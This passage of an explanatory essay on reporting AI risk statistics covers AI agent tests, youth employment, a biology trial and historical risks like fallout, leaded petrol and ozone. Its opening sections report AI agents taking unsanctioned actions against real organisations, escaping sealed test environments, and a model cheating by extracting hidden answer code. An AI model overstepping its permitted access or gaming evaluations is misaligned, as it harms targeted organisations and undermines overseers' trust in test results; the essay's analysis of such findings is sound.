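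The true uncertainty is greater because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and later agents found and used them. The average also doesn't show the large differences between models. Scientific American reported that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's counts give the following rates.

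| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 6.8% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The limit for the five other models comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for tests that record no incidents. If each run has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 44 clean runs the limit is 3/44, or 6.8%, so these models could misbehave in one run out of 15 and still have about a 5% chance of a clean record. A tester needs about 300 clean runs to claim a rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

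These percentages describe test runs, not ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents a hacking task and internet access, and had switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in public versions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, although agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of chatbot conversations would give a huge and meaningless number of attacks. Estimating a rate for ordinary use requires a sample of ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

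The testers removed the safeguards, but nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, so the result should not be dismissed as the testers' doing. AISI also warns that agents inside AI companies may work with privileged access, which is closer to the test conditions than a consumer chatbot's situation is. The 10 runs give a rough idea of how often agents behave this way under those test conditions.

Another count shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, compared with one affected run in about 12 at AISI. But Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed, and the models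 got out through a misconfiguration. If most of the runs offered no way onto the internet, those runs provide no evidence of what a model would do with internet access. A more informative denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could have reached a real target.

A newspaper can explain all this briefly. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) gave both numbers, described the internet access and disabled filters, and said the incident did not mean public AI systems were suddenly attacking people.

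### A 19% employment gap

In August 2026, economists at Stanford University reported that employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed jobs. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

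Suppose each set of occupations began with 1,000 young workers. The exposed set now has 890 and the other has 1,100. The exposed set has 210 fewer workers than the other, and 210 is 19% of 1,100.

It would therefore be wrong to say that employment in exposed jobs fell by 19%, and even less accurate to say that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Employment of the whole age group fell by only 1.9%. Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. The omission of "relative" is easy to miss. For example, Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger* refers to a "13 percent decline in employment", but the previous year's edition of the study had given that figure as a relative decline.

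On a simple comparison of growth, the gap widened by four points, from 15% in 2025 to 19% in 2026. The 13% figure from 2025 isn't comparable with the 19% because it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Readers who compare the two will wrongly conclude that the gap widened by six points.

Economists disagree more about the cause than about the figure. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates for the original finding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Without the adjustment, the change in young workers' employment was 17.9 percentage points worse in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. With it, the gap was 17.8 points.

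The economists' adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation made far more difference, lowering the estimate to about 9 points. If graduate jobs suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the lower figure is the better guide to AI's effect. But language models may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

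Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. They argue that working from home makes junior staff harder to supervise and train, and that it is most common in the occupations most exposed to AI. High exposure to either one, analysed alone, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained but the AI effect shrank sharply, and often they could not distinguish it from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI exposure still mattered after a similar adjustment in their own data, and they suspect that the different datasets explain the conflicting results.

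The timing of the decline in junior hiring doesn't settle its cause either. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and by November 2022 had merely returned to their earlier relative position. The decline then continued for more than three years. Remote work may also have made junior tasks easier to automate, as the Forked Lightning title suggests, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

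The size of the gap may also be specific to firms that use ADP. In a national census survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 2.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero, while the comparable figure in the ADP payroll data was 13.2. But the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK.

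Headline writers can cite serious research for either side of this dispute. The University of Warwick announced Lambert and Schindler's paper under the headline *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, although the economists write that they have not ruled out strong effects of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise describe their findings as descriptive, not causal. Their own summary has a more balanced title, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), but a reader could still take "AI employment gap" to mean a gap that AI caused.

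### A biology trial without a clear effect

Some people fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that idea with 153 novices, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

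Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement is about 85%.

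People could misuse these results to play down the risk or to raise the alarm. Saying that AI made novices 21% less likely to succeed would be misleading because the difference is noise. Nor do the results show that AI is no help to bioterrorists, since a small trial can miss a real effect. Saying that AI boosts virus-making skill by 40%, or by up to 160%, would also be misleading, because both figures come from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, and its interval includes the possibility that AI makes people worse.

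An advocate could also quote smaller results. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial also does not show what an attacker could do today. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not carry the work through from start to finish. These steps would make the task harder outside the trial. But AI models have improved since summer 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

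### One model, three time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The non-profit METR uses time horizons to track AI progress. Readers can easily mistake the figure for how long the system can keep running, so eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure this. Readers can also easily forget the 50% success rate. A system with a 10-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours.

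METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
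|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

From the same test data, a journalist could report that the model handles tasks of about a day and a half or of almost seven working weeks, depending on how cheating is counted. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so the lowest figure is the natural one to compare with its earlier results. But the rule may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval then stretched to more than five years of full-time work.

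METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained this by comparing the test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots. Nobody would average the two readings. The comparison works because it shows that the measurement is faulty without suggesting how dangerous the model is.

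### What an accurate short statement contains

A short report of a test or trial needs a numerator, a denominator, the conditions, a comparison and the uncertainty. For the AISI test it might read:

> In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations online. Testers had given them internet access and turned off safety filters. Nine of the 10 runs involved one model, while five other models had none in 44 runs combined. A repeat of the test could plausibly give a rate between 4% and 14%, but the rate in ordinary use is unknown.

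The biology trial fits into even less space:

> After eight weeks in a laboratory, 4 of 77 novices with mid-2025 AI models completed the core virus-making tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit from AI or a large disadvantage.

The employment gap is based on millions of payroll records, so chance is much less of a concern than which firms the data covers and what caused the gap. An accurate sentence would give both the 11% fall and the 10% rise, name the payroll company as the source, and say that economists disagree about how much of the difference is due to AI.

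Any single number for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would mislead readers, even if carefully qualified. A writer can accurately say that METR could not measure it reliably, because the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how the testers scored cheating.

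## How other invisible risks gained or failed to gain support

Chemists can measure strontium in a tooth or lead in blood far more reliably than anyone has measured an AI model's time horizon. Governments acted on radioactive fallout, leaded petrol and ozone depletion after scientists made such measurements, but the measurements may not have produced the laws, since decades of good data on household radon and climate change have moved the public and legislators much less.

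### Fallout in children's teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Fallout fell on islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Fallout was therefore an international issue more than four years before people in St Louis began sending children's teeth to a laboratory.

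The US Atomic Energy Commission was already measuring fallout in people. Its researchers looked mainly for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs like calcium and keeps in the bones for years. They worked in secret, and many of their samples came from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented.

In December 1958 the St Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group, began a public collection of milk teeth with scientists from Washington University. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that parents donated 320,000 teeth through schools, churches, dentists and scout groups, and that each child got a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The scientists compared teeth of the same type from children of the same age who had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late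 1954 contained 0.588 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, about three times as much as those from children born in late 1951. According to *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, levels in children born in 1963 were 50 times those in children born in 1950.

Those figures measured exposure, not harm. The committee wanted to follow the donors' health for 10 to 15 years but never did. Alvarez and Mangano cite later estimates of US deaths that range from 15,000 fatal cancers to as many as 695,000 excess deaths, though the estimates cover different tests and years.

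The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the baby tooth survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The dates make that hard to believe. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a ban in 1958, before the survey began. The first tooth results appeared in late 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association. Both superpowers became keener to ease tensions after the Cuban missile crisis that October. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive show that US negotiators were concerned with world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. Alarm about fallout was part of world opinion, but the survey contributed only a small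 part of that alarm.

The survey had a better chance of influencing the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. According to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, Kennedy argued for the treaty by speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". Eric Reiss, a physician from Washington University, testified about fallout in August. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the survey, later said that parents' letters swayed senators because the writers could explain exactly why strontium-90 was dangerous. Commoner was hardly a neutral witness, and neither is Joseph Mangano, whose organisation now holds the remaining teeth. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned for the treaty, remembered Kennedy saying in August that letters to Congress were running about 15 to 1 against it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to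 19.

The treaty also placed few limits on the armed forces, which could go on testing underground. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how Americans then lost interest in nuclear weapons. The treaty had removed the danger of fallout in their children's milk, but nuclear arsenals kept growing.

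### Lead in petrol and in blood

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. In 1924 five workers died after handling the additive at a New Jersey plant, so nobody doubted that it was poisonous in concentrated form. The dispute was over whether the traces in exhaust were harmful. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money, did much of the research for the next four decades. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that critics had to prove harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

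The first large cut in leaded petrol in the United States came mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, rather than because it harms people. Car makers chose the converters to meet the exhaust limits required by the Clean Air Act of 1970. From 1974, most large petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel for the new cars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also set health-based limits on lead in other petrol in 1973, after environmental lawyers had taken it to court. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued to overturn the limits and lost in 1976.

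The CDC, the US public health agency, then reported from a national survey that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 36.7% between February 1976 and February 1980, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. Its analysts ruled out season, income, region, laboratory error and chance as explanations. The fall closely tracked the decline in the amount of lead refiners used.

This measurement influenced the next rules, though it could not have caused the ones that produced the fall. In 1982 the Reagan administration was considering looser limits on lead in petrol, which small refiners wanted. The survey suggested that petrol contributed far more of the lead in blood than government models had assumed, and the EPA tightened the limits instead. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year, after estimating that the benefits would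 be several times the costs. By 1991 average blood lead was 78% lower than in 1978, according to a later CDC release.

Herbert Needleman and colleagues (1979) had also linked lead in children's shed teeth to lower IQ scores, a harm that parents could easily understand. But there was no mass movement for unleaded petrol. Lawyers, engineers and government economists did most of the work of getting lead out of petrol, and most drivers only had to use a different pump.

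### The ozone treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They had a chemical theory but had not observed any loss of ozone. According to Richard Benedick, who later led the US treaty negotiators, so many American shoppers still stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978 that the market collapsed before any regulation. Pumps and roll-ons did the same job, so shoppers gave up almost nothing by switching. The government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers kept finding new uses for the gases.

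In May 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. EARTH Magazine's *September 16, 1987* describes world leaders acting quickly after the discovery, but it also notes that governments had agreed on the framework for a treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months before the British paper appeared.

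The measurement of the ozone hole also proved less than it now seems to. An American scientist who joined research flights into the hole in 1987 told E&E News, in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, that there were still several competing explanations for it. Benedick adds that measurements had found neither the ozone loss that models predicted over the middle latitudes, where most people live, nor any of the expected harm. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after countries signed the protocol.

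Inside the US government, the decisive argument was about costs. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) documents that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, and officials from several other departments questioned the science and resisted deep cuts in CFCs. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, initially sceptical, compared the costs of controls with the value of avoiding deaths from skin cancer. They estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worthwhile.

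Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't yet have the answers, and six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA wanted. The economists' figures were only one influence on him. The secretary of state, George Shultz, had pressed him to decide, a scandal over arms sales to Iran had weakened the conservatives around him, and without a treaty the courts would probably have made the EPA restrict American firms alone. The White House chose not to publicise the decision, so a surge of public pressure that summer probably didn't cause it. The shoppers of the 1970s may have mattered more, because they had shrunk American firms' market and left the firms with less to defend.

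Better evidence then helped to strengthen the treaty. After the 1988 proof, governments tightened the timetable and extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. For both ozone and lead, governments first adopted a limited law on incomplete evidence, then a much stricter one once measurements had improved.

### Radon from rock and radon from a factory

Radon causes an estimated 21,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to the American Lung Association (2026). A cheap kit can detect it, and a fan and some pipes can usually remove most of it. Yet Healio's *Most adults do not test homes for radon exposure, unconcerned about risks* (2024) reports a survey of 1,006 adults in which 75% had never had their home tested and 55% were not concerned. *Using the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) for Exposure Tracking* shows that in each of three surveys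 in Washington State between 1990 and 1997, fewer than 9% of the people asked said their home had been tested.

This is partly because people don't know the danger. When health officials visited households in Madison County, Alabama, in 2017, only 23.9% of the people who had heard of radon knew that it could cause lung cancer, according to *Assessment of Community Awareness and Practices Concerning Indoor Air Pollutants*.

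But a study of unusually well-informed people suggests that knowing the facts is not enough to make people respond in proportion to a risk. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) reports on 141 New Jersey homeowners who had found high levels of radon and asked the state for a second test. They got 85% of the answers right in a quiz about radon, and many kept files of newspaper cuttings. Yet the radon level in their basement had a correlation of only 0.33 with how serious they thought the problem was, and 0.18 with whether they had begun or finished repairs. Squaring these correlations shows that radon levels accounted for about 11% of the differences in perceived seriousness and about 3% of the differences in repairs. Homeowners who knew more about radon in general didn't respond any more closely to their own reading. In interviews, many called the test result almost meaningless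 and wanted someone to tell them what to do.

*Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon* found from a random sample of 657 that homeowners who hadn't tested for radon tended to believe they were at less risk than their neighbours. State officials had feared panic, so they set up a telephone line and waited for people to call. Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987) reported in *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* that the most common response was apathy.

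People in the same state reacted very differently to radon from a factory. In 1983 officials discovered that builders in Essex County had put up houses on soil contaminated with radium, which gives off radon. At a hearing that December, they said they had tested more than 260 homes and found about 40 that needed work (New Jersey Senate, *Recent Findings of Radium and Radon Gas Contamination in Homes*, 1983). The first ventilation system was running within weeks, with help from federal emergency funds. The state later planned to mix contaminated soil with clean earth and dump it in a quarry near the rural township of Vernon. State experts considered the risk insignificant, but residents threatened civil disobedience and stopped the plan.

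*Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* (Russell, 1988) quotes Peter Sandman, one of the radon researchers, as saying that natural radon "has no villain". In Vernon, by contrast, people could see who was imposing the risk on them without their consent. Sandman defined risk, as the public understands it, as hazard plus outrage. Sandman and colleagues (1993) later tested the idea with invented newspaper stories about a chemical spill. Readers thought the spill was riskier when the story described an evasive agency and angry neighbours, and these details affected their view more reliably than large differences in how dangerous the spill was.

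Besides blame, the two cases differed in what people had to do and what it would cost them. The people of Vernon had a single official decision to fight and would owe nothing if they won. A homeowner with natural radon had to buy a test, then perhaps a ventilation system, and the house could become harder to sell. Some indifference to radon may also be reasonable. The EPA estimates that only about 2,900 of the 21,000 people radon kills each year have never smoked, so the risk to someone who has never smoked is much lower than the total suggests.

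Radon can be measured well and fixed cheaply, and no powerful opponent resists action because no large industry profits from it. These advantages did not lead to enough testing and repairs when millions of people each had to act separately. AARST, a trade body for radon contractors, cites an EPA estimate that every dollar spent on testing and repairs returns $2.72 to $4.54. Congress passed a radon law in 1988, but the law funded information and state programmes and set no limit for private homes.

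### Climate change and organised doubt

In 1989, 63% of Americans told Gallup that they worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. The share has mostly stayed between 50% and 70% since. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2023 which of 21 issues should be top priorities for the president and Congress, climate change came 17th. Many Americans have worried about climate change for more than 30 years but given it low priority, even though scientists record temperatures in thousands of places every day.

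Protecting the ozone layer gained support more easily than action on climate change partly because the remedy affected less of the economy. Replacing CFCs affected a few dozen industries, but replacing fossil fuels affects transport, heating, farming and most of the world's electricity. Benedick adds that ozone negotiators expected harm that was clear, global and only decades away, whereas in 2001 scientists could not yet predict when or where climate change would do serious damage. He also blames some campaigners for encouraging a sense of panic during the hot summer of 1988, when magazine covers showed the Eiffel Tower half under water. Public interest faded when the next summers were ordinary.

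Organised doubt, in which an industry funds or publicises challenges to the evidence to delay regulation, also played a part. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traces several of the same scientists through the disputes over tobacco, ozone and climate.

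A doubt can be reasonable even when a company benefits from it. Scientists were uncertain about ozone before 1988, and when the British government stopped paying for research in Antarctica, the American chemical manufacturers' association took over the funding because it wanted to know the answer either way. But doubt can also persuade people when it misrepresents the evidence. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, which raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished when people also saw a misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed. Warning them about the petition in advance preserved part of the gain.

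Telling people that scientists agree raises their estimates of that agreement much more than their support for action. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries, in a study of more than 10,000 participants, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by almost half a standard deviation, while their worry about climate change rose by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

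Different framings have done little better. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) tried justifying climate policy by its benefits for the economy, communities or health, but this didn't reliably raise support more than the usual argument about reducing risk. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The most effective raised belief in climate change and support for climate policies by only two or three points out of 100, and none persuaded people to put more effort into a task that paid for tree planting. Many participants had heard these arguments for years, so opinions on a less familiar subject might change more.

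In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that warming had begun. Congress passed its first major climate spending law 34 years later, in 2022. The law relied on subsidies instead of a carbon tax, and Congress repealed many of those subsidies in 2025.

### When the disaster does not come

Campaigners who succeed in preventing a disaster leave little evidence that they were right. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, businesses and governments spent $300 billion or more fixing this "Y2K" bug. Very little happened on 1 January, though a few systems did fail. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

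A quiet New Year is what one would expect both from a real danger that the repairs removed and from a false alarm. Suppose someone thought the two equally likely, and expected a quiet New Year with 95% probability if the danger was real and repaired, and with certainty if it was false. After the quiet New Year, the probability that the danger had been real is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

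An observer who sees that countries that made extensive Y2K repairs were unharmed learns almost nothing about whether the danger was real. Countries that made few repairs would be better evidence. If a real danger had only a 30% chance of leaving them unharmed, then seeing them unharmed lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 23%. The economist John Quiggin (2005) used such a comparison to argue that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on old computers and used software that others had already fixed.

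The swine flu campaign of 1976 is a clearer case of preparing for a disaster that would not have happened anyway. Early that year a new strain infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine appeared to cause roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December.

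Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978), who reviewed the swine flu affair for the government, criticised officials for deciding in a single step to make the vaccine and give it to everyone, without saying what evidence would make them stop. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. The reviewers did not fault them for taking the virus seriously. David Sencer, who ran the CDC then, still argued 30 years later that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

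One objection to issuing warnings is that each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning. Research on weather gives this some support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of past warnings had been false. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed coastal residents who had lived through two unnecessary hurricane evacuations, few said that false alarms would decide whether they left next time.

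Sceptics raise the same objection about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Supporters of the delay can say that it had little downside and gave OpenAI time to look for harm, while sceptics can say that the harm was imaginary. As with Y2K, the uneventful outcome fits both accounts. Most AI warnings also have the weakness that they give no date by which they would count as wrong.

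### What carries over to AI

The table compares the five long-running cases. They are famous because of how they turned out, so they are not a fair sample of invisible risks.

| Case | What scientists measured | What made it noticeable | Main opponents | Cost of the remedy | Time until law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Strontium-90 in milk and teeth | The 1954 bomb test, children's teeth | Advocates of weapons testing | Low, since tests moved underground | 9 years (1954 to 1963) |
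| Leaded petrol | Lead in blood and teeth | Workers' deaths, later children's IQ scores | Additive makers, some refiners | Moderate, and below the benefits | 49 years (1924 to 1973) |
| Ozone | Ozone over Antarctica | Spray cans, the ozone hole | Chemical firms, some cabinet members | Low once substitutes existed | 4 years to the US spray ban, 13 to the treaty |
| Household radon | Radon in indoor air | Very little | No large industry | Low, but each owner pays | No federal limit for private homes |
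| Climate change | Temperature, carbon dioxide | Heatwaves, storms | Fossil fuel companies | Very high | 34 years (1988 to 2022), then partly repealed |

In the first three cases, a small number of organisations could remove most of the danger. Three governments carried out nearly all the nuclear tests, and a few refiners and chemical companies made the leaded petrol and the CFCs. The same is true of frontier AI models, because only a few companies can train them. Those companies are also easy to identify and blame, so in this respect AI is more like the contaminated soil at Vernon than radon from natural rock.

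However, the public may be outraged about a different hazard from the one that worries experts. Russell describes an EPA exercise from the 1980s in which about 75 officials ranked 31 environmental problems. They ranked hazardous waste medium to low and radon relatively high, while opinion polls showed the reverse. A campaign that draws on anger about data centres could likewise win rules on noise, water or electricity without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. Something similar happened with the nuclear test ban, when the public stopped worrying about nuclear weapons once the fallout had gone.

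AI risk has no standard unit like the picocurie, which measures radioactivity. Two laboratories that test the same tooth should get nearly the same result, but the rate at which an AI agent misbehaves depends on the task, the safeguards and the tester's definition of misbehaviour. The danger of losing control of AI also does not build up in anyone's body, so parents cannot have their own child tested for exposure to it. A particular incident can still draw public attention to the risk, as the 1954 bomb test did for fallout.

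CFCs did not change between 1974 and 1987, so each year of research added to knowledge of the same chemicals. AI developers replace their models within months, and the models used in the biology trial with novices were out of date by the time it was published. Even the nine years that the test ban took would cover many generations of AI. Legislators could follow the pattern of the lead and ozone rules, starting with a modest law and having experts review it regularly, but the reviews would have to happen much more often to stop an early law from locking in the wrong rule.

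The argument that worked on Reagan's economists is much harder to repeat for AI because people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and a safety rule would cut the chance of it by a tenth. If that chance is 10%, the rule saves 3.4 million lives on average. If it is 0.01%, the rule saves 3,400. Serious people hold views at least that far apart, and an official could justify almost any level of spending by choosing among them. The ozone estimate also rested on uncertain models, but the estimated benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the conclusion would have held even if the models were wrong by a factor of 50.

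AI safety advocates cannot honestly claim a consensus like the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet, because surveys of AI researchers show that many assign some probability to human extinction, but not that they agree on how likely it is. Organised efforts to spread doubt about AI risks would also be harder to recognise than those of the lead and tobacco industries, because AI companies fund both sides of the fight over regulation and their own executives make some of the most alarming forecasts.

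## What opinion polls show about concern and priority

Many Americans have worried about climate change for decades without ranking it among their top priorities, and polls from late 2026 show a similar pattern for AI. Most people say AI worries them and want it regulated more, but far fewer rank it alongside prices, jobs and health care.

### Concern in late 2026

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers human survival and safety rules. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports results from Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos. CBS News worked with another polling firm, YouGov. Navigator Research, a polling project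 that serves progressive campaigners, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Dates and sample | What pollsters asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, US adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
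| CBS News (YouGov) | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
| Navigator Research | Early October, US public | Whether AI needs more or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |

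Sampling error could move the AP-NORC or CBS figures by about three points, but asking a different question can change the result much more. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but far fewer people expect extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a "high risk" of it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In The Argument's poll in early summer, 27% thought it likely. People can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen, so it would be wrong to report Quinnipiac's result as showing that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

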